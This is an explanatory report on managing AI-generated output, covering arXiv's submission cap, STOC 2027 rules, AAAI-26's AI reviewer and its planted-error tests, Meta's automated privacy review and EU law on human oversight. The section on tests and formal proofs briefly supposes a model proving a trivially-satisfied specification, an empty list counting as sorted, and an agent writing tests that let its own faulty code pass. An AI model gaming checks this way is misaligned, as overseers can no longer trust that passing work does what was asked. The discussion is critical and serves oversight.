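arXiv had already tried narrower measures. In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-generated work.

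Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose only 1%, from about 1,345 to 1,360. Growth of 40% a year equals almost 3% a month, so the cap may have slowed the increase, although one month is too short to tell.

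A per-person limit can't hold down total submissions if enough people submit. At two papers each, 21,076 people could have sent in all of October's submissions. The blogger telescoper (2026) also pointed out that the limit applies only to the person who submits the paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting.

Suppose 1,000 people submit ten papers each in a month and 30,000 submit one each, for a total of 40,000. A cap of two papers each would cut this to 32,000. If AI then helped everyone write two papers a month, the total would rise to 62,000 without anyone breaking the rule. The cap would address Dietterich's complaint about a few prolific submitters, but it would do little about a general rise in output. The waiting time for an ordinary paper would be a better measure of the cap's success than the monthly submission record.

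Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's cap on submissions limits published science to what volunteers have time to check, even though researchers with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days. Rejected submissions also count towards the cap, so one mistaken rejection uses up half of an author's monthly allowance. The second point is stronger. Researchers can still make discoveries when arXiv limits what they post on its site, but honest and productive ones have to wait because others sent in poor work.

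### The STOC 2027 rules

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, must judge whether papers are correct and important, which takes much longer than arXiv's checks. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding the solution or why the problem matters. The organisers worried about being flooded with papers, about mediocre work and about talks by authors who couldn't answer basic questions.

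The committee adopted several experimental rules. Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions. Authors must give their names and agree to have their papers posted publicly. Public posting also lets reviewers use language models without breaching confidentiality. STOC lets authors use AI too, but they must disclose any substantial use.

Each submission also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author appears and explains the problem, the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but must give the talk themselves. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

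STOC's organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. The conference lists 1,665, or about 17 for each of its 99 committee members if only one member reads each paper. Nobody knows how many there would have been under the old rules. ITCS, another theory conference, received 66% more submissions than the year before, and ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, received three times as many.

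The video moves some of the work from reviewers to authors. A reviewer can often tell within minutes whether someone understands a proof, while the author may need days to prepare. Watching all 1,665 videos, at 25 minutes each, would take committee members almost 700 hours, so it makes sense to leave viewing optional.

But a video is better evidence of understanding than of correctness. A speaker can confidently present a proof with a subtle mistake, or present a correct proof badly because of nerves. The rule allowing rejection for a poor talk alone is therefore harsh, even if it saves time. STOC says production quality won't count, which helps, but fluency may still influence reviewers.

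### Sampling, tests and formal proofs

An organisation that can't limit how much AI-written work it receives can still limit how much of it people read. The developers who read every line of production code but let agents work freely on prototypes were already deciding what to read based on risk. A company could make this a rule and have people read all code that handles passwords, payments or deletion.

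In the earlier example, an engineer produced 4,500 lines a day. If a tenth of them were high-risk, a colleague could read those in 68 minutes and a random 5% of the rest in another 30. The review would take about an hour and 40 minutes instead of 11 hours, and the sample would give some idea of what problems the company was missing in the unread code.

A program is hard to review in pieces because its parts depend on one another. A function that converts dates may look harmless until the payroll system uses it. Sampling single lines is a poor way to find faults that arise when two parts interact, so reviewers should sample whole changes and read the surrounding code.

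Automated tests can run on all the code every time an agent changes it, which makes them especially useful for repeated fixes. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that nobody would need to look at the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured exactly what the client wanted. Those conditions are hard to meet. Suppose a shop wants to give a discount on orders above £100, and an agent misreads this as £100 or more. If the agent also writes the test, the test will check for a discount at exactly £100, and the faulty code will pass.

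*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* cites a 2025 study of programming tasks in which code that passed its tests was often unfit for use. Testing whether a program gives the right answer won't show whether another engineer would struggle to maintain it. Tests are still a better use of reviewers' time than skimming the code, especially if a person decides what to test and reads the expected results.

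A formal proof goes further because it covers every possible case. The author writes each step in a precise language, and a program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the previous ones. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and whether it runs to ten pages or 10,000. Naito excludes work that a machine can verify this way from the capacity argument.

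People still have to check that the proof shows the program does what it is supposed to do. For example, a model could prove that its sorting program always returns an ordered list when the program only returns an empty one, which is technically in order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A reviewer can check those two conditions in a minute, while reading the proof might take days.

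Machine-checked proof saves the most time in mathematics and in small, critical pieces of software. Most programs have no complete specification to check against, and nobody can write one for "a page that customers find easy to use". At STOC, a proof checker could settle whether a formalised theorem is true, leaving committee members to judge whether it is interesting. But most scientific papers rest on experiments and interpretation, which a proof checker can't assess.

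### AI reviewers at AAAI-26

The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence received more than 30,000 initial submissions for 2026, about twice as many as for 2025, and recruited more than 28,000 people to review them and oversee the process. It also tried an AI reviewer, described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026). The system, built on OpenAI's models, wrote a review of each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. It finished in less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered by donating computing credits.

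The system examined each paper in five stages, covering framing, presentation, experiments, technical correctness and significance. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for related work. It then wrote a review, criticised the draft and revised it. People inspected results from the first 30% of the papers before the system processed the rest. A model also checked the finished reviews for problems such as revealing an author's identity, and people looked at its findings.

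The AI review was clearly labeled, gave no score or recommendation, and appeared beside at least two human reviews. It didn't replace any human reviewer, so the pilot tested AI as an additional reader and didn't reduce anyone's workload.

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires about individual reviews, 2,009 of them about AI reviews. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.48 points higher for thoroughness. But they also thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors. About 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Only 14% of the committee members who responded said an AI review had changed their view of a paper.

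Taking part was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. The ratings also measure what people thought of the reviews rather than whether they were right. An author may prefer a review that lists many small corrections to one that says the main idea isn't new. In written comments, people most often criticised the AI's judgement of novelty and significance.

To measure accuracy, Biswas and colleagues had a language model insert 783 errors into papers accepted the previous year. They then compared the full system's reviews with those produced by a single request to a model, using a judge model to check whether the reviews identified each error.

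| Planted error concerned | Caught with a single request | Caught by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Framing of the problem | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Experiments | 52% | 75% |
| Technical correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The stage that looked for errors about significance caught 53% of them, but only 45% appeared in the final review, so the system lost some while combining its findings. The published rates don't include human reviewers, so they can't show whether people would have caught more. They also don't count false alarms, which could waste a lot of authors' time.

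AI reviews also take time to read, and several respondents complained about their length. At $1 each, reviews of all of arXiv's October submissions would cost about $42,000. At five minutes per review, moderators would need more than 3,500 hours to read them, equivalent to about 22 people working full time for a month. To save labour, moderators would have to let the AI screen out papers they could ignore, and AAAI did not try this.

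### Whether AI reviewers share the author's blind spots

A model that reviews a paper or program written by a similar model may make the same mistakes. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the same request to two agents and trusted the answer more when they agreed. That is reasonable if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right if both learned the same false claim from similar training data.

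Catch rates for planted errors can hide this problem, because authors can use AI reviewers too. Suppose a draft contains 100 errors, and the author uses an AI system to find and fix 64 of them. If the conference then runs the same system, it may find very few of the remaining 36 because it already missed them once, though a second run might catch some by chance. A human reviewer who caught half of those 36 would find 18, even though the human's catch rate is lower than the system's rate on planted errors.

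People also miss errors, and often the same ones as each other. Naito cites an analysis which found that about one in 20 papers accepted after human peer review at two computer science conferences in 2025 had at least two references that a model had probably invented. Berger and colleagues found that people can also share a blind spot with AI, even when they haven't seen its answer.

Naito rejects using AI to check AI because a fallible checker must itself be checked, but as stated, this argument would also rule out human reviewers. Naito's argument about responsibility is stronger. A reviewer who signs a report based on an untested AI check is vouching for work that no one has reviewed. Naito also warns that a lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer errors. If AI halves the error rate but triples the number of papers, the number of faulty papers rises by 50%.

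The AAAI survey suggests that people and AI notice different things. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had raised a concern a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. These are impressions, but a conference could measure the overlap by giving human and AI reviewers papers with the same planted errors. If people caught 60 of 100 errors and the AI caught 64, together they would catch about 86 if their misses were independent. They would catch only 74 if both caught the same 50.

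This kind of comparison requires knowing which reviews people wrote. Naito cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated. If those reviews were spread at random, about 11% of papers with three reviews would have at least two that were AI-generated. If those two agreed, the person deciding on the paper might mistake them for the independent judgements of two experts. AAAI labelled each official AI review, which at least prevented that mistake for reviews from its own system.

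## Meta's move from human to AI privacy review

The AAAI conference added AI reviews to its human ones. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, went further and gave software most of the work of checking new products for privacy and other harms. Until 2025, Meta's risk reviewers had to approve a new feature before it could reach users. AI now makes the first check in most cases, and the reviewers concentrate on products that look novel or risky. This gives them more time for hard problems, provided those problems are referred to them.

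### What the Federal Trade Commission requires

In 2012 Facebook (now Meta) settled a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. The FTC alleged that Facebook had let users restrict who saw their information but had still shared it with outside app developers. Facebook agreed to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional audit it every two years for 20 years. In a letter to a member of the public who wanted a fine, the FTC (2012) explained that it could not impose one for the original conduct, but that Facebook would face penalties if it broke the agreement.

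The government alleged in 2019 that Facebook had done so, partly by misleading users about their control over their data. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, which the Department of Justice called the largest civil penalty in any FTC case, and accepted a stricter order.

The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires a privacy review before Meta introduces any new or modified product, service or practice. The review must assess the risks to users' information, the safeguards, and whether users get enough notice and, where necessary, give consent. Meta must record the safeguards and the decision.

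A product that poses a "material risk" needs a longer written statement that also lists any known safeguards Meta decided against and explains why. The order's examples include completely new products, products for minors, and products involving health, financial or biometric information. Every quarter, Meta's compliance officers must send these statements and a list of all review decisions to the chief executive and an outside assessor.

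The assessor, whom the FTC must approve, examines the programme every two years and may not rely mainly on what Meta's managers say. If Meta changes a safeguard between assessments, the assessor must evaluate the new one separately. The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must certify each quarter that the programme complies in all material respects.

The order doesn't explicitly require a person to carry out the product review. It mentions "manual reviews" only for monitoring outside apps, where it also requires automated scans. It also requires Meta to adjust its programme in light of "new or more efficient technological or operational methods". Automation by itself therefore doesn't appear to breach the order. People remain responsible for the programme, but Zuckerberg may base his certificate on summaries and colleagues' certificates, so his signature doesn't mean that anyone has examined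 a particular product.

### From human approval to an "instant decision"

Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* describes a process in which specialists from different departments assess each project and can require changes before launch. If they disagree with the product team, the dispute goes to senior managers and ultimately to the chief executive. Meta reviewed about 1,400 products, features and data practices a month this way. More than 3,000 of its employees worked mainly on privacy. Meta had already begun to automate parts of the process by reusing past reviews of similar projects.

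In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. According to internal documents, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. Before launching, the team would confirm that it had met those requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those with new risks, but the product team would decide whether to ask for a human review. By Baum and Laux's test, Meta's reviewers had been in the loop because nothing launched without them, but they would no longer be in the loop for most products.

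Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", but the documents showed it was considering automated reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. The FTC's order lists products for minors as an example of material risk, so Meta could hardly call a review of such a product low-risk. However, it could automate a routine youth-safety check on other products.

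According to the documents, decisions about products and user data in the European Union would remain with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland. This may give European users some protection from the change, but it doesn't guarantee that a person there reviews every feature.

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Shibu's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (2025) reports that Michel Protti, the chief compliance and privacy officer for products, told staff that technology could now handle routine work. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), citing a New York Times report, adds that AI would review low-risk updates, with people auditing them later, and that people would still review anything with high or novel risks. A hundred jobs are only about 3% of 3,000, but most of the employees who left had been reviewing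 projects, so the share of reviewers who lost their jobs was probably higher.

AI may not explain all the cuts. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* notes that the published parts of Protti's memo refer to "automated" processes rather than AI, and that Meta had hired very heavily earlier in the decade.

In March 2026, Protti described the new system in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. The system fills in documents, lists the legal requirements that apply to a product, and scans proposals and code for problems while engineers are still working on them. In most cases AI makes a "first pass" and experts check its accuracy. But Protti wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default", so it is unclear how many products an expert looks at before launch.

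### Meta's case for automation

Meta carries out tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and hundreds of data protection laws around the world keep changing. No reviewer could remember all these laws, but software can search them for every product and apply the same standard each time. Protti adds that experts often used to spend hours collecting information and filling in forms before a review could start. They can now spend that time on new and difficult cases.

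Automated checks may also find faults that a reviewer reading a proposal would miss. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause* (2023) describes one in Messenger Kids, an app in which Meta promised that children could talk only to contacts their parents had approved. For about a year from June 2018, the Android version let some children into group chats with unapproved people because it didn't check whether everyone in the group had permission to chat with everyone else. The safeguard was sound on paper, but the code had a mistake. A program that scans code might have found it, though nobody has shown that Meta's would.

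Consistency also has a drawback, since a faulty automated rule could affect thousands of products before anyone noticed, compared with the few dozen a careless reviewer might misjudge.

### What former employees and EPIC object to

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts" and that Meta does not evaluate them primarily on privacy. Allyn and Bond report that Meta judges product teams partly on how fast they launch. Meta says privacy is also a core part of how it evaluates engineers. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks.

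Meta as a whole has a strong financial reason to be careful. In August 2026 it agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by nearly every US state and territory over its treatment of young users (Smalley, 2026, *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections*). In October a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion for misleading the public about data privacy (Law360, *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*). But such costs arrive years after a launch, when the product manager may have moved on. This makes Krieger's objection persuasive, especially if product teams can decide whether an expert sees their work.

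The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, objects to the use of AI itself. In EPIC's *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue that AI repeats patterns in past reviews, so it can't identify new risks and would learn to approve whatever Meta had approved before. They add that a good assessment considers who will use a product and how it might affect them, as well as how the technology works. For example, Facebook once let advertisers choose which racial groups saw housing adverts, and a review limited to data security could have approved that feature.

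A language model can suggest misuses that appear in none of its examples, and may suggest some that a busy reviewer would miss, so the claim that AI can't identify new risks is too strong. The warning about past approvals is better founded, because Meta says it reuses earlier reviews. If those were too lenient, the software could repeat the mistake across many similar products.

People also made serious mistakes under the old system. EPIC cites an internal policy that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Legal, policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji blame such decisions on the company's priorities, which would influence both human and automated reviews. They want the law to require companies to publish their risk assessments so that outsiders can examine them.

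### Fixed rules and a model's judgement

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account, telling the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." According to Sherman, people write rules in advance where they can, such as rules for deleting data, and software applies them. A person handles issues that the system flags or that the rules don't cover.

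A rule such as "delete location data after 90 days" produces the same result every time, and anyone can read, test or correct it. But it covers only the cases its writers foresaw, and it works only if the system has the right facts. A language model can interpret a description that no rule covers, but its answer may change with the description's wording and is harder to check.

Suppose a feature suggests people as friends if they have used the same wifi networks. The questionnaire asks whether the feature uses location data, and an engineer answers no because it doesn't use GPS. The location rule is then not applied, although wifi networks can reveal where someone lives and works. A model given the design might flag the mistake, or it might rely on the engineer's answer.

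Sherman's statement fits a system of fixed rules better than the one Protti later described, in which AI looks for risks and suggests remedies. If a model selects which rules apply to a product, it makes an important part of the decision, even if people wrote every rule.

### When a risky product looks safe

If the system wrongly labels a product low-risk, the product launches without expert review, so experts can't correct the mistake. Meta also might not write the longer statement that the FTC's order requires for material risks. The product would then appear in the quarterly report only as an entry in the list of decisions, where the assessor would have little reason to notice it.

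Suppose 100 of the products Meta launches in a year have a serious problem, and experts who review every product find 80 of them. In the new system, software sends 80 of the 100 to experts and mislabels the other 20 as low-risk, but its standard requirements fix the problem in six of those 20.

| Arrangement | Found by experts | Fixed by software | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts review everything | 80 | – | 20 |
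| Software sorts, experts still find 80% | 64 | 6 | 30 |
| Software sorts, experts find 90% | 72 | 6 | 22 |

Even if the extra time helps experts find 90% of the problems they see, the new system misses slightly more than the old one. If m is the share of risky products that the software mislabels, the share of problems found is

0.9(1 − m) + 0.3m = 0.9 − 0.6m.

This reaches the old rate of 80% only if m is at most about 17%. The figures are invented, but they show that to judge the system, Meta has to know both how well its experts handle the cases they receive and how many risky products the software never sends them.

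Later audits can help measure this, but they need to be large. At 1,400 reviews a month, automating 90% would produce about 15,000 automated decisions a year. If 20 of those concerned risky products, a random audit of 300 would have about a two-in-three chance of missing all of them. Auditors would have to check about one decision in seven to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and by then the product might have been in use for months.

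Meta could make sorting safer by sending every product that poses a risk on the FTC's list of material risks to a human reviewer, whatever the software's result. It could also audit borderline products more heavily and let reviewers choose to review a project without the team's consent.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The most direct test would be to give human reviewers and the automated system the same random sample of new products, without showing either the other's conclusions. A separate panel would then examine the products they disagreed on and some they agreed on, because both can miss the same risk. Meta could also submit made-up proposals with known problems, including some with questionnaire answers that make them look harmless. Privacy incidents after launch would provide further evidence, although a rise might only mean that Meta was launching more products.

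Meta told NPR that it audits the automated decisions, and Protti called the results "more accurate and reliable" in a 2025 memo. But Protti's 2026 article gives no error rate for either system and no comparison between them. A count of reviews completed or hours saved would not show whether the new system misses more than the old one.

The public can't tell how good the old reviews were either. The assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, examined the human-run programme between October 2020 and April 2021. It found that the main elements were in place but that gaps and weaknesses required "substantial additional work". The findings on privacy review are redacted in the public version of the FTC's document.

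### The dispute over the FTC's powers

Those findings led the FTC to propose tougher terms in 2023, two years before NPR reported the automation. Under those terms, Meta would have to stop releasing new or modified products until the assessor confirmed that its privacy programme had no material gaps. Meta sued to block the proposal, and an appeals court revived its challenge in May 2025, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*.

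The case was still in progress in late 2026. MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt* (2026) reports that in April the government defended the FTC's power to change its own order. In November Meta's lawyer argued that only the federal court in Washington has authority over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. The dispute began before the automated reviews, but its outcome could affect them. If the FTC wins and adopts its proposal, Meta will need the assessor to approve the whole programme, including the AI, before it can launch anything new.

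The existing order requires an assessment of the change. Protiviti's first assessment period ended in April 2021, and each later one lasts two years, so the period covering most of the automation should end in April 2027. The assessor then has 60 days to finish the report. Meta must send it to the FTC but doesn't have to publish it.

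## What European law requires of a human reviewer

The FTC's order leaves open whether a person must carry out Meta's privacy reviews. European law is more specific about when people must take part, and three provisions matter most for generative models. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions about people. Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Article 50(4) of the act requires organisations to label certain AI-generated texts unless a person has reviewed them.

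All three could apply to a council in an EU country that uses one chatbot to draft public notices, recommend whether applicants should receive housing benefit, and write the letters that tell them the result.

### Decisions that a machine makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone housing benefit meets this condition. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022), an American research organisation, points out that the rule is older than today's AI. An EU directive of 1995 already contained a version of it.

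The EU's highest court treats the article as a ban, so it protects claimants who never object. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. According to Covington's *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025), an organisation relying on the contract or consent exception must let people obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

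A council would almost always need such a law, because it has no contract with a claimant, and the claimant can hardly consent freely if refusing could mean losing their rent money. Even stricter conditions apply to health data, which many benefit claims include.

Under an Article 22 exception, therefore, a person may become involved only after the decision, and often only when the claimant asks. Otherwise, a person has to take part before the decision is made. PANELFIT, an EU-funded research project, quotes advice from European regulators that an organisation without an exception should not go ahead with a fully automated process, but can increase human intervention until the process is no longer fully automated.

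A London council would face looser rules. Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but a 2025 act relaxes it for decisions that don't use health data or other sensitive information, according to *Humans in the lead* (2026), LOTI's report on automated decisions in public services.

### What makes human involvement meaningful

In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection regulators explained that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by adding a person who routinely accepts the machine's result. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant information. The organisation should also record how far people are involved and at what stage.

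The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving their score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and its customers made the decisions. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the law, because the lender couldn't explain how SCHUFA had reached the score, and SCHUFA could have denied making any decision.

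By the same reasoning, the chatbot's recommendation could count as the council's decision even if an officer signs it. But the court did not define "strongly", and counting how often officers follow the chatbot wouldn't show whether they rely on it strongly. If the chatbot is right about 98% of claims, careful officers will follow it about 98% of the time and careless ones will follow it every time. The council has to check what officers do with the 2% it gets wrong.

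The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers still chose whether to send a suspect to a rehabilitation programme, but they followed the rating so frequently that it came close to being the decision. The EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it acted alone. This advice is cautious, because staff may have good reasons to follow a good system, but it makes the organisation responsible for showing that its reviewers have some effect.

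The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) describes the working conditions that reviewers need. It is a self-assessment for EU institutions, so meeting it doesn't prove that a process is legal, but a council could adopt most of it. Reviewers' job descriptions should state that they may override the system, and they should be able to halt it altogether without fear of punishment. They should have a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks while reviewing. At least two people should independently check decisions with legal effects.

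The workload limit may be the most useful item because it is easy to verify. If reading a housing benefit file properly takes 20 minutes, an officer can review at most 22 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. If a council assigns each officer 60 files a day, the officer has seven and a half minutes for each. A regulator could reasonably doubt that such officers consider all the relevant information, whatever their job descriptions allow.

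The EDPS also wants organisations to record and analyse every override, regularly plant errors, and test how well reviewers decide without the system. The results would help a council answer the question the SCHUFA ruling leaves open.

### Article 14 and systems that people can stop

Article 14 of the AI Act covers only high-risk systems. A system is high-risk mainly because of its intended use, so a general-purpose chatbot isn't high-risk by itself. The act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants, grading students, assessing creditworthiness, helping judges research and apply the law, and deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. A chatbot built to recommend housing benefit decisions would therefore be high-risk. Article 14 would not cover most image generators, coding assistants and writing aids, or a tool that helps a lawyer draft a brief.

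The company that provides a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

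Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output. The council could comply by having an officer on the loop, who watches the system and can stop it, but the council would then need an exception under Article 22. Article 14 is stricter only about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. For these, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

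Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially when a system makes recommendations. Awareness is a weak remedy, since even doctors trained to evaluate AI did worse when its recommendations were wrong. But the act also requires oversight measures to match a system's risks, so a regulator could argue that a benefits system should hide its recommendation until the officer has made a first judgment.

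If a council uses an ordinary chatbot for a high-risk purpose that the maker did not intend, the act treats the council as the provider. The council would then be responsible for the design of a system built on a model it can't inspect or retrain. This is a strong reason to buy a purpose-built system, or to keep the chatbot away from decisions about eligibility.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The EU set fixed new dates instead of adopting the Commission's plan to make the start depend on whether companies had the support they needed to comply. The new date for the listed uses, including public benefits, is 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The delay applies to both providers and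 organisations that use these systems. The remaining high-risk rules, which cover AI in regulated products such as medical devices, follow in 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

Systems already in use before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, the act as passed in 2024 required public authorities to bring their older systems into line by August 2030. The council has obligations before then, because Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to its benefit decisions.

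### Article 50(4): label the text or review it

Since 2 August 2026, an organisation that publishes AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on a matter of public interest has had to disclose that AI generated or altered it. This duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define review as "the deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by people who know the subject. These reviewers must at least check the facts. Correcting the grammar, relying on another AI system, approving a text at a glance or having an editorial policy is not enough. If AI makes a substantive change after the review, the organisation has to label the text or review it again.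 If an editor compares an AI news summary with the original article, that should count as review, but skimming the summary for style would not.

Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. A company, a public body or an individual can hold it, and readers should be able to find the holder's contact details easily. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which may interpret the act differently.

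The section on published text in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which comes from a working group chaired by Anja Bechmann, sets out what records of human review are enough. Signatories outside the media need a policy that names who holds editorial responsibility and describes the review staff and procedures, but they don't have to document each review. Media companies can rely on their existing editorial standards. Signing is voluntary, but Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, consider the code adequate for showing compliance. Organisations that don't sign can expect more questions from regulators.

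Leaving out individual records saves small organisations a lot of paperwork, but it makes the rule harder to enforce. If a council publishes a false notice, its policy can't show whether anyone read that notice first. The council would do well to record the reviewer's name, the time and the facts checked. The record takes a few seconds to make and would be the council's best evidence in a dispute.

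Organisations that break Article 50 risk fines of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. Each country decides how far it will fine its own public authorities.

Article 50(4) doesn't oblige anyone to review a text. If a council publishes 20 notices a week and spends ten minutes checking each, the reviews take more than three hours, whereas adding labels takes almost no time. The council could publish an unread notice with the wrong date for a water shut-off and still comply with the article, as long as it labelled the notice. It may be liable for the error under other laws. According to the code, labels are meant to tell readers about a text's origin, not its trustworthiness.

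### Three jobs for one chatbot

The council's duties depend on what the chatbot does, even if every request goes to the same model.

| Chatbot's job | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 14 | AI Act Article 50(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a public notice | Does not apply | Does not apply | Label the notice, or review it and take responsibility |
| Recommend a benefit decision | Applies if officers merely approve | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Does not apply |
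| Write the letter after an officer has decided | Does not apply | Probably does not apply | Does not apply |

A notice about a road closure concerns public administration, which the European Commission counts as a matter of public interest. Someone who knows about the closure should check the streets, dates and diversions before the council publishes the notice. If the press office then asks the chatbot for a shorter version, someone has to check that version too. The guidelines treat a machine translation as reviewed only if a person has reviewed the translation itself. The council would therefore have to label a Turkish translation of the notice unless a Turkish speaker had checked it.

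The guidelines' example of an AI-generated safety warning is harder to interpret. They accept the warning if a public official approves it before it goes out, but elsewhere they reject approval without real engagement, and in an emergency an official may have two minutes. The guidelines are probably best read as saying that a short check can be enough if the official knows the situation and compares the warning with the facts, since a flood warning may contain only a place, a time and an instruction.

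The benefit letter goes to one person, so the council doesn't publish it and Article 50(4) doesn't apply. The recommendation behind it needs much closer attention. Suppose a claimant's declared income conflicts with the tax records. The EDPS uses a similar case to argue that a benefits system should recognise when a claim doesn't fit its rules and pass it to a person. The officer should then read the file, ask the claimant about the conflict and be free to reach a different result. If the officer approves the chatbot's draft because it sounds reasonable, the decision would probably still count as solely automated.

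The simplest solution is for the officer to decide the claim first and for the chatbot to write only the letter. The council then avoids most of these duties, and the officer doesn't see a recommendation that might influence them. The officer still has to check the letter, because the chatbot could misstate the amount or the appeal deadline. The council would save less time, since reading the file is probably the longest part of the job.

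### What Ireland's regulator found

Many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so its Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads in enforcing the GDPR against them. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. This supervision is separate from formal investigations. Companies voluntarily discuss a product with the DPC, which tries to find problems before the product reaches the European market.

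In those five years, the Data Protection Commission (2026) dealt with about 180 AI products and services from companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Most of these discussions led to recommendations. A deputy commissioner told a conference in May that AI accounts for 25% of the regulator's dealings with companies, and generative AI for 79% of that share (Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*). Generative AI therefore accounts for about a fifth of all its dealings with companies.

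The most common problem was that companies told people too little. *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026) states that 72% of the supervisors' decisions involved transparency. These were presumably recommendations, since the DPC's charts count the issues cited in recommendations. Some companies had withheld information for reasons they considered legitimate, for example because fraudsters who knew about a detection system might evade it. The DPC replied that companies must inform people before using their data, even if they explain the use afterwards. It also criticised notices that are hard to find. For the council, this means telling claimants about the chatbot on the application form instead of on a privacy page that few will open.

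The DPC credits its supervision with significant improvements in transparency, children's protection and other areas. But the DPC is assessing its own work, and it sees only part of the market. It handled an average of 36 AI products a year, far fewer than the number of products and features Meta alone used to review in a month. Human review of decisions was also a minor subject in the report, which has about one page on automated decision-making and about seven on the legal basis for using personal data.

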